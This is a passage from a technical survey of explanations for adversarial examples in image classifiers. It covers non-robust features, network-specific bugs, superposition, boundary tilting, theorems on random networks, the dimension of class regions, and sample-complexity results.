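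A classifier that uses only the strong feature is nevertheless robust. It is 95% accurate, and no attack with a radius below 1 reduces that accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that robust classifiers must give up some ordinary accuracy in this setting. After the attack, an input with y = +1 whose strong feature is right looks exactly like a natural input with y = −1 whose strong feature is wrong. A very accurate classifier must output −1 for nearly all of those natural inputs, so it also outputs −1 for nearly all of the attacked ones. If its ordinary error rate is δ, its accuracy under attack is at most 0.95δ/0.05, or 19δ, which is 19% for a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy.

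Photographs are more complicated than this, because their features aren't independent and no one knows how many weak ones they contain. But Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour in linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training on only the pixels most closely related to the label produced a robust classifier, and adding less closely related pixels raised accuracy but reduced robustness.

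### Why do attacks transfer between networks?

A perturbation computed against one network often fools another that started from different random weights or has a different design. In the weak-features problem, this happens because every accurate classifier has to use the weak features, so a shift that reverses those features can fool them all. Ilyas and colleagues similarly propose that perturbations of photographs transfer because networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features.

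They tested whether transfer depends on shared features by training five network designs on the next-class images made with a ResNet-50. Designs that scored higher on the clean test set after this training were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained normally. This is consistent with the shared-features explanation, though five designs are a small sample.

Concentration of measure by itself implies only that each network has errors nearby, and different networks' errors could lie in different directions. Fawzi and colleagues' generator theorem guarantees a shared perturbation for classifiers that mostly agree, but only at sizes much larger than those of the attacks that transfer in practice.

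### Perturbations that teach a new network nothing

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* uses "bugs" to mean flaws in a classifier that reflect nothing useful in the data. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that attackers can exploit such flaws as well. He trained eleven networks on the same CIFAR-10 images and attacked one of them. Each step of the attack pushed that network towards a wrong label while keeping the other ten at the right one.

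With an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, this attack made the first network return the chosen wrong label for 98.6% of images, compared with 99.6% for the usual attack. But only 0.8% of the perturbed images made a newly trained network return that label, compared with 52.1% for the usual attack. The perturbations also contained no features that helped a new network classify clean images. When Nakkiran repeated the next-class experiment with them, the new network labelled 2.5% of clean test images correctly and gave the shifted label for 75.9%.

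He also built a dataset with no non-robust features on which a network can still become vulnerable. The images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little noise in each pixel and 10% of the labels swapped. With pixels scaled from −1 (black) to 1 (white), a simple linear classifier is robust to ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.9. A network trained until it had memorised nearly all of its 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, changed its prediction on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, so its vulnerability came from overfitting to the wrong labels.

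Nakkiran also objects to the definition of non-robust features. If a term that is zero on natural images but changes sharply near them is added to any robust feature, the sum agrees with the original feature on all the data, yet an attacker can reverse it. Every dataset therefore has "useful, non-robust features" in this sense. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows such combinations. But these combinations cannot explain the result of their experiment, because an attack on one would change only the useless term, and the new network would not have learned to recognise clean images.

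In reply to Nakkiran, Engstrom and colleagues write that they never meant to deny that bugs can cause adversarial examples. They list overfitting, concentration of measure and high dimensionality among the causes that other researchers had already proved possible. They claim that fixing bugs won't eliminate adversarial examples as long as networks also use non-robust features. They add that Nakkiran's results fit the relationship they had found between learning and transfer, since his perturbations don't transfer between networks and a network trained on them doesn't learn to classify normal images.

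Crawford and colleagues measured how often a standard attack relies on each weakness. They trained four extra copies of a network from different random starting weights. For each perturbation, they compared the change in the copies' average output with the normal difference in that output between images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the copies also classify the image differently, while a score near 0 means the perturbation exploits a peculiarity of the attacked network. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a score below 0.10.

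| ℓ∞ radius | Ordinary network: robust accuracy | Ordinary network: low scores | Adversarially trained: robust accuracy | Adversarially trained: low scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Very small perturbations mostly exploit peculiarities of the individual network, while larger ones mostly change patterns that all the copies use. At the usual radius of 8/255, nearly every successful attack on the ordinary network changes these shared patterns, but more than a third of successful attacks on the adversarially trained network do not.

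These shares don't measure how much removing either weakness would improve robustness. At 8/255, a standard attack on an ordinary network almost never produces a bug, yet Nakkiran could produce one for 98.6% of images at the same radius. Most images evidently have both kinds of adversarial example within that radius, so a defence against only one kind would leave the network vulnerable to the other.

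### Do other learning methods use the same features?

If non-robust features carry real information about images, they should also help other learning methods. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* with three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of one image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. The researchers applied each method to the robust or the non-robust version of CIFAR-10, then used a linear classifier to predict the labels from the network's output.

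Li and colleagues divided the resulting accuracy by what the same method achieves with the original images. The lowest ratio across these three methods and ordinary supervised learning was 0.791 for the robust version and 0.307 for the non-robust version, although supervised learning did well on the non-robust images. Attacks transferred well between different network designs trained on labels, but poorly between learning methods, even when the design was the same. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one learning method and have little real use.

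This narrows the original claim without refuting it. The definition requires only that a feature predict the label, and the new networks in the relabelling experiment correctly classified clean photographs they had never seen. Training without labels may not reward learning such patterns. For example, a faint pattern contributes little to the error in a reconstructed patch, and the random cropping and colour changes of contrastive learning may destroy it. The features also came from a supervised network.

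The result affects how to interpret the scores of Crawford and colleagues, because their copies shared one design and one training method. A pattern that all the copies use may be one that supervised networks learn from the data, not one that any good learner would need. The explanation of transfer also still holds, but more narrowly, because networks share weaknesses mainly when they learn in similar ways.

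### Too many features for too few dimensions

A more recent explanation is based on how a network stores its features. Here, a feature is a concept that a layer represents as a direction in its output space. A layer with m outputs has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. If it represents more features than that, some directions overlap, and activating one feature also slightly activates others. Researchers call this superposition when the network can still read the features back well enough. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that superposition works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are active in any one input, so they rarely interfere with each other.

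An attacker can use this interference. Suppose a layer with two outputs represents four classes as steps in different directions, with A to the right, C to the left, B up and D down. An input with evidence of 1 for A, 0.8 for B and none for C or D is correctly classified as A. If the attacker adds evidence of 0.3 for C, it cancels part of the evidence for A. A's score falls to 0.7, and the network classifies the input as B, even though the input still contains more evidence for A than for any other class. With four outputs, each class could have its own output, and evidence for C would not affect the choice between A and B.

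Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks whose correct answers they could recompute after every perturbation. When the layer had as many outputs as there were classes, 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those calculated from the overlaps between features, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 means identical directions). Whether attacks transferred between networks depended on whether the networks arranged their features alike. The transfer rate rose from 5% when the inputs were uncorrelated to 98% when strong correlations forced every network into nearly the same arrangement.

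In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that superposition and adversarial vulnerability affect each other in small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 outputs and then reconstructed them. Making the features sparser increased superposition and, apart from one dip, vulnerability. Adversarial training reduced both.

The evidence from photographs is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the final scores, then checked whether the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two outputs, but 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. The two-output network labelled only 58.7% of unaltered images correctly, against 89.3% for the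 other, so the effect was weakest in the network that most resembled a normal one. In networks without a narrow layer, strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 because it led the network to use fewer dimensions. These correlations describe the pattern of an attack, so they don't show how many attacks would fail if the overlaps disappeared.

Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition in ImageNet networks, since no one knows how to change superposition directly in networks that large. They trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct a layer's outputs from a few active features at a time. The autoencoders worked better on more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But a network that no longer uses non-robust features may simply have fewer features to store, in which case the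 explanation of Ilyas and colleagues would predict the same result. It is also unclear how well autoencoders identify a network's features. Shi and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several tests.

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. Gorton and Lewis suspect that it may be the main cause, and suggest that the relabelling experiment works because perturbations activate mixtures of useful features. Neither study measured how much of the vulnerability on photographs comes from superposition.

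Adding outputs to a layer gives its features more room and reduces interference between them, whereas in the concentration theorems more dimensions bring errors closer. But high dimension also makes superposition possible, because a large space has room for many almost perpendicular directions. The last hidden layer of a common ImageNet network with 1,000 classes has 512 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically overlap by about 0.04. An attacker who activates 500 other features by 0.05 each, with the right signs, can change the reading of a target feature by about 0.9. As with the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues, many negligible contributions add up because the attacker aligns them.

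### Where each explanation is needed

The concentric spheres example shows that geometry can place errors close to correctly classified inputs even when an attack exploits no useful feature. The quadratic network's output, a weighted sum of squared coordinates, splits into two parts. The first, the average weight times the squared length of the input, is useful and robust because it separates the spheres. The second, which comes from unequal weights, averages zero on both spheres and does not predict the label. An attack that stays on a sphere can change only the second part, so the errors it finds are bugs in Nakkiran's sense.

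Features alone also don't explain why random noise is so much less harmful than an attack, because that difference depends on the number of dimensions. In the example with two numbers, a random step would often be nearly as damaging as a chosen one.

However, the relabelling results and the pattern of transfer depend on what networks learn from the data, which concentration theorems leave out. The gain from training on robust features does too, since the dimension and distribution of the test images did not change. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, features also explain more of what standard attacks do than concentration does. Prescott and colleagues' searches showed that concentration makes only a little vulnerability unavoidable there, while Crawford and colleagues found that nearly all successful attacks on an ordinary network changed patterns that its copies also used.

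## Does the trained network itself bring errors close to images?

The concentration theorems describe the space of inputs and hold for any classifier. But ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have errors much closer to their images than those theorems require, so the function a network computes may be part of the cause. Small changes in pixel values may change its output sharply, or its decision boundary may run close to the images through regions that contain no images. High dimension can still matter in both cases, through its effect on the network's weights.

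### Many small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the results. An ℓ∞ attacker who changes each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by ε‖w‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the n weights have average absolute value m, the shift is εmn. With m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 1 for a CIFAR-10 image and 47 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

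Designers build deep networks from units such as ReLUs because nearly linear behaviour makes training easier. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected a single step to fool these networks. Their attack computes the gradient of the loss once, then moves every pixel value up or down by ε according to the gradient's sign. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a linear classifier for 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%, and it fooled a deep network on 89.4% of digits. As they increased ε along a fixed attack direction, the deep network's class scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of values.

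They used the same idea to explain why adversarial examples made for one model often fool another. If deep networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, they should make similar mistakes. When an adversarial example fooled both a deep network and a linear classifier, the two gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. When one fooled both the deep network and a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near particular points in the input space, their labels matched 54.3% of the time.

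Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the classifier's output, w·x, also grows in proportion to the number of pixels n if the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions, so a larger image does not increase the attacker's relative advantage. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size, both with an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling the classifiers on 99% of digits took a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones, a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

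The objection holds for smooth weights that match the shape of a digit, because the products of weights and pixel values then add up consistently. With random weights, most of the products cancel and the attacker's advantage grows with n, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found. So higher dimension helps the attacker when the weights are poorly aligned with the images.

Linearity in high dimension isn't enough to produce adversarial examples either. Tanay and Griffin made 100 × 100 images whose left half is random noise and whose right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the classifier's boundary. That change has an ℓ2 length of about 35 and is obvious to a viewer.

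### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation relies on directions in which the data barely vary. Suppose inputs have two coordinates, the first with a standard deviation of 1 and the second with a standard deviation of 0.001, and the classifier's boundary cuts across the first. Tilting the boundary towards the second coordinate hardly affects how it divides the data, since the inputs vary too little in that direction to end up on the other side. But the tilt brings the boundary much closer to every input. The table shows results from their formula for normally distributed data.

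| Tilt | Inputs whose label changes | Typical distance to the boundary, relative to no tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.06% | 50% |
| 81° | 0.2% | 16% |
| 89° | 1.8% | 1.7% |

Ordinary test accuracy therefore gives little information about the tilt. In an extreme case, Tanay and Griffin rescaled the MNIST digits so that every direction had the same variance, then trained a linear classifier on them. Rounding errors had left traces of variance in directions that should have had none, and the rescaling magnified them. The classifier had a test error of 1.5%, yet perturbations of length about 10⁻¹⁸ changed its answers.

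Tanay and Griffin studied why training tilts a boundary by measuring the angle between a trained linear classifier and the one that assigns each image to the class with the nearer average. On MNIST, the angle was about 4° with a strong penalty on large weights and about 83° with a weak one. At 83°, the classifier had begun to fit individual training digits, which lowered its test accuracy. Test error was lowest between these two angles, so some tilt was useful. They distinguish this useful tilt from the tilt caused by overfitting, and suggest that adversarial examples for deep networks come from a non-linear version of the overfitting tilt.

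The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues counts against the overfitting part of this proposal. If the perturbations had exploited only overfitting, new networks trained on the perturbed images would not have learned to recognise clean photographs. Useful tilt fits the experiment well, because a direction with little variance can still separate the classes. In the example with two numbers, the best classifier gave most of its weight to the faint second one. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt, which would explain why perturbations computed on robust networks look more like parts of real images.

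A boundary can tilt when the data has just one direction with little variance, so this mechanism works even in two dimensions. High dimension makes tilting more likely, because images with thousands of correlated pixel values have many such directions.

### Errors near every input of a random network

A series of theorems avoids assumptions about data altogether by studying networks with random weights. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, consider a network with k hidden units:

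f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ aᵢ ψ(wᵢ·x).

Each unit forms a weighted sum of the d inputs and applies a fixed function ψ, such as the ReLU. The weights in wᵢ are drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, and each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. The sign of f(x) is the label. The input x is fixed in advance and has length √d.

The proof combines three facts, each true with high probability:

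- The output f(x) is of order 1, because most of the random terms cancel.
- The gradient of f at x also has a length of order 1.
- The gradient hardly changes until one moves a distance comparable to √d.

Near x, then, the network is almost linear with a slope of about 1, and its output is only about 1 away from zero, so a single gradient step of constant length changes the output's sign. Relative to the length of the input, the step is about 1/√d, or 1.8% for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.26% for a 224 × 224 colour image. The theorem requires the number of hidden units to be less than exponential in d and, for ReLU networks, to exceed d by a logarithmic factor.

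Daniely and Shacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, had earlier proved a similar result for fully connected ReLU networks of constant depth in which every layer is narrower than the one before. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended it to deep networks whose layer widths do not differ exponentially. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the restriction on width and allowed a wide range of functions ψ.

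These theorems apply to any image and a random classifier, whereas the concentration theorems apply to random images and any classifier. The proof in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* relates the two cases by rotating the input space, which doesn't change the distribution of a network whose first-layer weights are random. Testing one image on a random network is therefore equivalent to fixing the network and rotating the image at random. For a fully connected network, the rotated image is a uniformly random point on a sphere. If the network gives each label to half of the sphere, then by the isoperimetric inequality nearly every point is close to a point with the other label.

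Convolutional networks are harder to analyse because they apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, which leaves the weights less free to vary. The rotations in that 2025 proof mix only the channels at each position, so its bound on the distance from an image to an error depends mainly on the number of channels. A colour photograph has three channels, too few for the theorem to guarantee an adversarial perturbation with a smaller norm than the image itself.

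Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, found adversarial perturbations at a relative distance of order 1/√d, where d is the total number of input values. They showed that a single gradient step finds such a perturbation with probability at least 95%. They call this distance essentially the smallest possible, because even a random linear classifier requires it. Their proof splits each convolutional layer into separate frequencies, which keeps the matrices small enough to use standard bounds on how much a random matrix can stretch its input. The proof covers smooth activation functions but not the ReLU. It also requires the number of channels at every layer to be at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of positions, and not to rise much from one layer to the next. This last condition may exclude image networks,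 which usually expand three colour channels into dozens in their first layer.

### What survives training?

The theorems cover most settings of the weights, but training produces very unusual ones. A random network's labels are unrelated to the content of the image, so its "adversarial examples" are only changes in prediction. Adversarially trained networks often have the same architecture as vulnerable ones, so a theorem about most weights can't show that every trained network with that architecture is vulnerable.

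Ordinary training also seems to bring boundaries closer to images than random weights do. In the two-layer ReLU model with random weights, the distance from an image to a change of label is about the image's length divided by √d, multiplied by the absolute value of a standard normal variable. For a CIFAR-10 image with every pixel value at 0.5, the length is 27.7 and √d is 55.4, so the distance is about 0.5 times that absolute value. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.25 would then change the label for about 38% of random networks. In the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, an ordinary trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified 95.5% of test images under attack at this radius. The comparison is rough because their network was much deeper and had ten classes instead of two.

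It is also unclear how close trained networks are to being linear. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces joined together. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly which pieces lie on the line from an image to its adversarial version. The line crossed many pieces, and lines in the attack direction tended to cross more than lines in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linearity assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation. The result rules out exact linearity, but many pieces with similar slopes can still form a nearly linear function. Bartlett and colleagues proved that this happens in random ReLU networks, whose gradient can change abruptly even though the function is nearly linear over a large ball.

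Results from multi-step attacks are harder to reconcile with a linear explanation. On a linear function, one step finds the worst ℓ∞ perturbation, so further steps would gain nothing. On real networks, attacks that recompute the gradient after each small step work better than one-step attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network against their one-step attack and reduced its error rate under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. But as Bubeck and colleagues note, Madry and colleagues later showed that networks trained this way still fail under multi-step attacks. Near-linearity makes many ordinary networks easy to fool with one step, but removing that weakness doesn't make them robust.

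### Directions that the data leave free

Training can leave a network's random initial weights unchanged in directions where the data do not vary, as probably happened with the enlarged CIFAR-10 images. Suppose all training images lie in a flat 20-dimensional subspace of the 3,072-dimensional pixel space. Each gradient descent update to a first-layer unit's weights is a combination of training images, so it also lies in the subspace. The part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value. At the start, this part accounts for more than 99% of the squared length of a typical weight vector. It has no effect on the training images, but an attacker can use it by moving an image out of the subspace.

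This argument explains how a network can classify images well and still misclassify points close to them, as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell observed. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved that adversarial examples exist for trained two-layer ReLU networks when the data lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace. The argument also implies that smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights should help, because both shrink the part of the weights that the data never change.

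The argument holds exactly for pixels that are always black, such as those at the corners of many MNIST digits. But photographs vary at least slightly in every direction, so training does adjust the weights, and the result is closer to Tanay and Griffin's tilting. Their linear classifiers tilted towards directions with little variance but never towards directions with none, because a classifier can fit the training images more closely only by using directions in which they vary.

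The dimpled manifold model, which Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel proposed in 2021, describes how the decision boundary might come to lie so close to the images. In this model, the images lie on a thin curved sheet in pixel space. Early in training, the boundary moves close to the sheet. Later, it bends to one side or the other of each image, forming shallow dimples. The network can then classify all the images while its boundary stays close to each of them, so a short step perpendicular to the sheet changes the label.

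These explanations predict that attacks mostly leave the set of natural images, and the generator experiments of Zhang and colleagues support this. But the explanations can't account for all adversarial examples, because Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) found some that stay on the image manifold, and Gilmer and colleagues found some that stay on the data manifold in the concentric spheres problem. An error on the manifold is an ordinary mistake on an input that could occur naturally, so fresh test data could in principle reveal it. Lowering the test error would remove some of these mistakes, but errors off the manifold can remain however low the test error is.

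### How much of image space does a network call "cat"?

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines the whole region that a network assigns to a class, including parts far from real images. It defines this region, which it calls the network's perceptual manifold for the class, as all images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. The paper argues that if the "cat" region extends in almost every direction through the pixel cube, every photograph of a dog or truck must lie close to it.

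To sample the region, they start from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly change it in the direction that increases the probability of "cat", keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. They stop once the probability passes 0.9. They repeat this up to a million times, then estimate the dimension of the resulting set of images in two ways.

The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the images along their principal components:

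(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

A set that varies equally in three directions and in no others has a ratio of 3. If the variances are 1, 1 and 0.01, the ratio is 2.02, so directions with little variation add little to it.

The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates dimension by dividing each image's distance to its second-nearest sample by its distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, the probability that this ratio exceeds μ is about μ⁻ᵈ. The median ratio is therefore about 2 on a line but only about 1.035 in 20 dimensions, where the two nearest samples are usually almost equally distant. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with d, so the method gives only a lower limit on the dimension of class regions.

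| Images | Pixel values | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Class region, ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Natural bedrooms and similar scenes | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
| Class region, CLIP | 150,528 | above 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

CLIP compares images with written descriptions, so Salvatore and colleagues used a threshold on the similarity between image and text. The region for a string of random letters had about the same dimension as the region for "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both looked like noise. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the participation ratio was above 130,000. Goodfellow and colleagues had already shown that noise can produce confident answers. They fed Gaussian noise to a CIFAR-10 network, which gave some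 class a probability above one half in 93.4% of cases.

### Why would dimension affect distance?

Salvatore and colleagues use a toy model to connect dimension with vulnerability. They replace the class region with a solid ellipsoid of dimension d, centred at a random point in a cube of dimension D. The average squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

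where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, each of which adds 1/6, as it does for two random points in the cube. The second term is the distance left to cover within the ellipsoid's own directions if the point lies beyond its surface.

For ellipsoids with radii between 6 and 30 and D = 3,072, the reported squared distance falls from about 500 when the ellipsoid is low-dimensional to about 50 when it has all 3,072 dimensions. The formula gives about 11 for the full-dimensional ellipsoid because it treats it as a ball. But even a squared distance of 50 means a distance of about 7, which is fourteen times the usual ℓ2 radius. The model therefore shows how higher dimension could bring a region closer to other points, but not close enough for benchmark attacks.

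The result also depends on the radii. If every radius were 1 instead of 6 to 30, the squared distance to the full-dimensional ellipsoid would be about 468, compared with 509 for one of dimension 20. A small ellipsoid can extend in every direction and still be far from most points.

### The test on 18 networks

If large class regions cause vulnerability, robust networks should have smaller ones. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from a public leaderboard, with robust accuracies from 0% to above 70% at 8/255. Networks with higher robust accuracy had class regions of lower dimension. The participation ratio, a measure of dimension, fell from about 3,060 to about 250 in the most robust networks, which is still far above the value of about 10 for natural images. As the dimension fell, the distance from a noise image to the class region rose. Distances from natural images to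 the "truck" region were only slightly shorter than those from noise and varied across networks in the same way. The correlations also held for robust ImageNet networks.

Samples from most class regions looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the recognisable samples came from the horse, dog and deer regions, which had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Robust accuracy and participation ratio are only loosely related. An older network had 43.21% robust accuracy, but the ratio for its frog region was 3,016, almost as high as in a network with no robustness.

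### Dimension, volume and noise

Salvatore and colleagues infer from the difference in dimension that networks confidently assign exponentially more images to a class than people do. But that is a claim about volume, which is a separate property from dimension and which they did not measure. A network's output changes continuously with its input, so if one image has a probability above 0.9, all images within some tiny distance of it do too. Strictly speaking, every such class region in the CIFAR-10 cube therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, in both robust and fragile networks. The same is true of human vision, since a cat with a trace of random noise in every pixel still looks like a cat. The low dimensions reported for people come from collections of photographs, which contain only a small part of what people would recognise.

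Short distances from noise images to a class region are weak evidence that the region is large. By the isoperimetric inequality for the cube, any region that fills even one ten-billionth of the cube lies within about 2.5 of at least half of all noise images.

The estimates also depend on where the search begins. A million images of uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the value for the ordinary network. That network needs only a small change to classify noise confidently, so its samples keep nearly all the variation of the starting noise. A robust network requires a much longer search, which replaces more of the noise with patterns the network associates with the class. The measured dimension may therefore largely reflect how far the search had to go, in which case its correlation with distance is partly built into the method. Starting from plain grey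 images or photographs would show how much of the result depends on the noise.

The 0.9 threshold makes the comparison between networks less fair. Ordinary networks often give the correct class a probability of at least 0.95, but robust networks typically give it only 0.6 to 0.7 on test images they classify correctly. A typical photograph of a horse therefore lies inside the ordinary network's "horse" region but outside the robust network's. To reach 0.9 in the robust network, an image must show the class's patterns unusually strongly, which could lengthen the search and make its results more alike.

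Even if the dimension estimates were accurate, a correlation across 18 networks wouldn't identify the cause. Adversarial training moves decision boundaries away from images, and class regions could become more compact as a result. Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features can't explain why robust networks compress the whole region. But a network that doesn't rely on faint patterns would need larger and more recognisable changes before it confidently classified noise as a cat, so the non-robust features explanation could predict the same correlation. The compression also does little to align class regions with natural images. Even in the most robust networks, the main directions of a class region overlap with those of photographs only slightly more than they would by chance.

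The proposal nevertheless differs from the concentration theorems because it concerns the shape of class regions, which experiments can change through training, rather than the number of pixel values, which is fixed. Salvatore and colleagues note that none of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to reduce the dimension of its class regions. Training a network to do so without adversarial examples, and then attacking it, would test whether lower dimension makes a network robust or only accompanies robustness.

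## If a robust classifier exists, why has training not found it?

Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are far more fragile than concentration of measure forces them to be, so more robust classifiers probably exist and training has missed them. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four mutually exclusive explanations for why all known classifiers are vulnerable:

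- No robust classifier exists.
- Finding one takes too much training data.
- The data suffice, but the computation would take too long.
- Researchers have not found the right algorithm yet.

If the strong claim were true, no robust classifier would exist. The other explanations attribute adversarial examples to learning. Another explanation, from research on network size, is that practical networks are too small to represent a robust classifier.

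### One example for ordinary accuracy, several for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed two Gaussian classes. An input from class y (+1 or −1) is yθ plus independent noise with standard deviation σ in each of its d values, where θ is an unknown vector of length √d. A simple learner flips the signs of the training examples from class −1, averages all the examples, and uses the result, w, as the weights of a linear classifier.

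Suppose d is 3,072, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 4. After training on one example, new inputs from class +1 have an average score w·x of about 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 914. The average is 3.4 standard deviations above zero, so the classifier is wrong about 0.04% of the time.

An ℓ∞ attacker can lower a linear classifier's score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. After one example the weights are mostly noise, with an average absolute value of 3.3, so an attack with ε = 0.5 lowers the score by about 5,050 and makes it negative for nearly every input. With the ideal weights, w = θ, the same attack would lower the score by only 1,536 and almost never succeed. A robust classifier therefore exists, but learning it requires more examples to average away the noise in the weights.

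| Training examples | Error without attack | Error at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 98% |
| 2 | 0.0002% | 82% |
| 4 | below 0.000001% | 26% |
| 8 | below 0.000001% | 0.8% |

Averaging n examples cuts the noise in each weight to σ/√n. While noise dominates the weights, their average absolute value is about 0.8σ/√n, and the attack stops working once ε times this value falls below about 1. The number of examples must therefore grow as ε²σ². Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow as the fourth root of d, the fastest growth at which one example still suffices for ordinary accuracy, so the number of examples needed for robustness grows as ε²√d. They also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. If θ is random and the number of examples is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, the average error under attack is close to one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

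Geometry contributes to this result. The one-example classifier has a flat boundary, so its errors are as far from typical inputs in ℓ2 distance as the isoperimetric inequality allows for its error rate. Too little data causes the errors, and the concentration of the Gaussian classes still puts most inputs close to them.

The theorem is a poor guide to how many photographs a robust classifier needs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, the square root of which is only about 55, and the dataset has 50,000 training images. The requirement also depends on the distribution. In a second model, every value is +1 or −1 before perturbation. Linear classifiers again need many examples for robustness, but a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 needs no more than it does for ordinary accuracy, because rounding removes small perturbations. MNIST images are mostly black and white, and adding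 a similar rounding step greatly reduced the number of images needed for robust training.

Experiments on photographs show the kind of data shortage the theorem describes. When Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network, it correctly classified almost all its training images under attack, but only 47% of the test images. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of the test images correctly, so most of its failure to generalise was in robustness. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy stopped improving with more data well before robust accuracy did.

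### Enough data, but no efficient method

Bubeck and colleagues argue that data is not the main obstacle. Suppose a learner has a finite list of candidate classifiers, at least one of them robust. It can attack every candidate on the training examples and keep the one with the fewest errors. The chance that a fragile candidate looks robust on a random sample falls exponentially with the sample size, so the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Schmidt and colleagues' hard problem is essentially a choice among 2^d distributions, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough.

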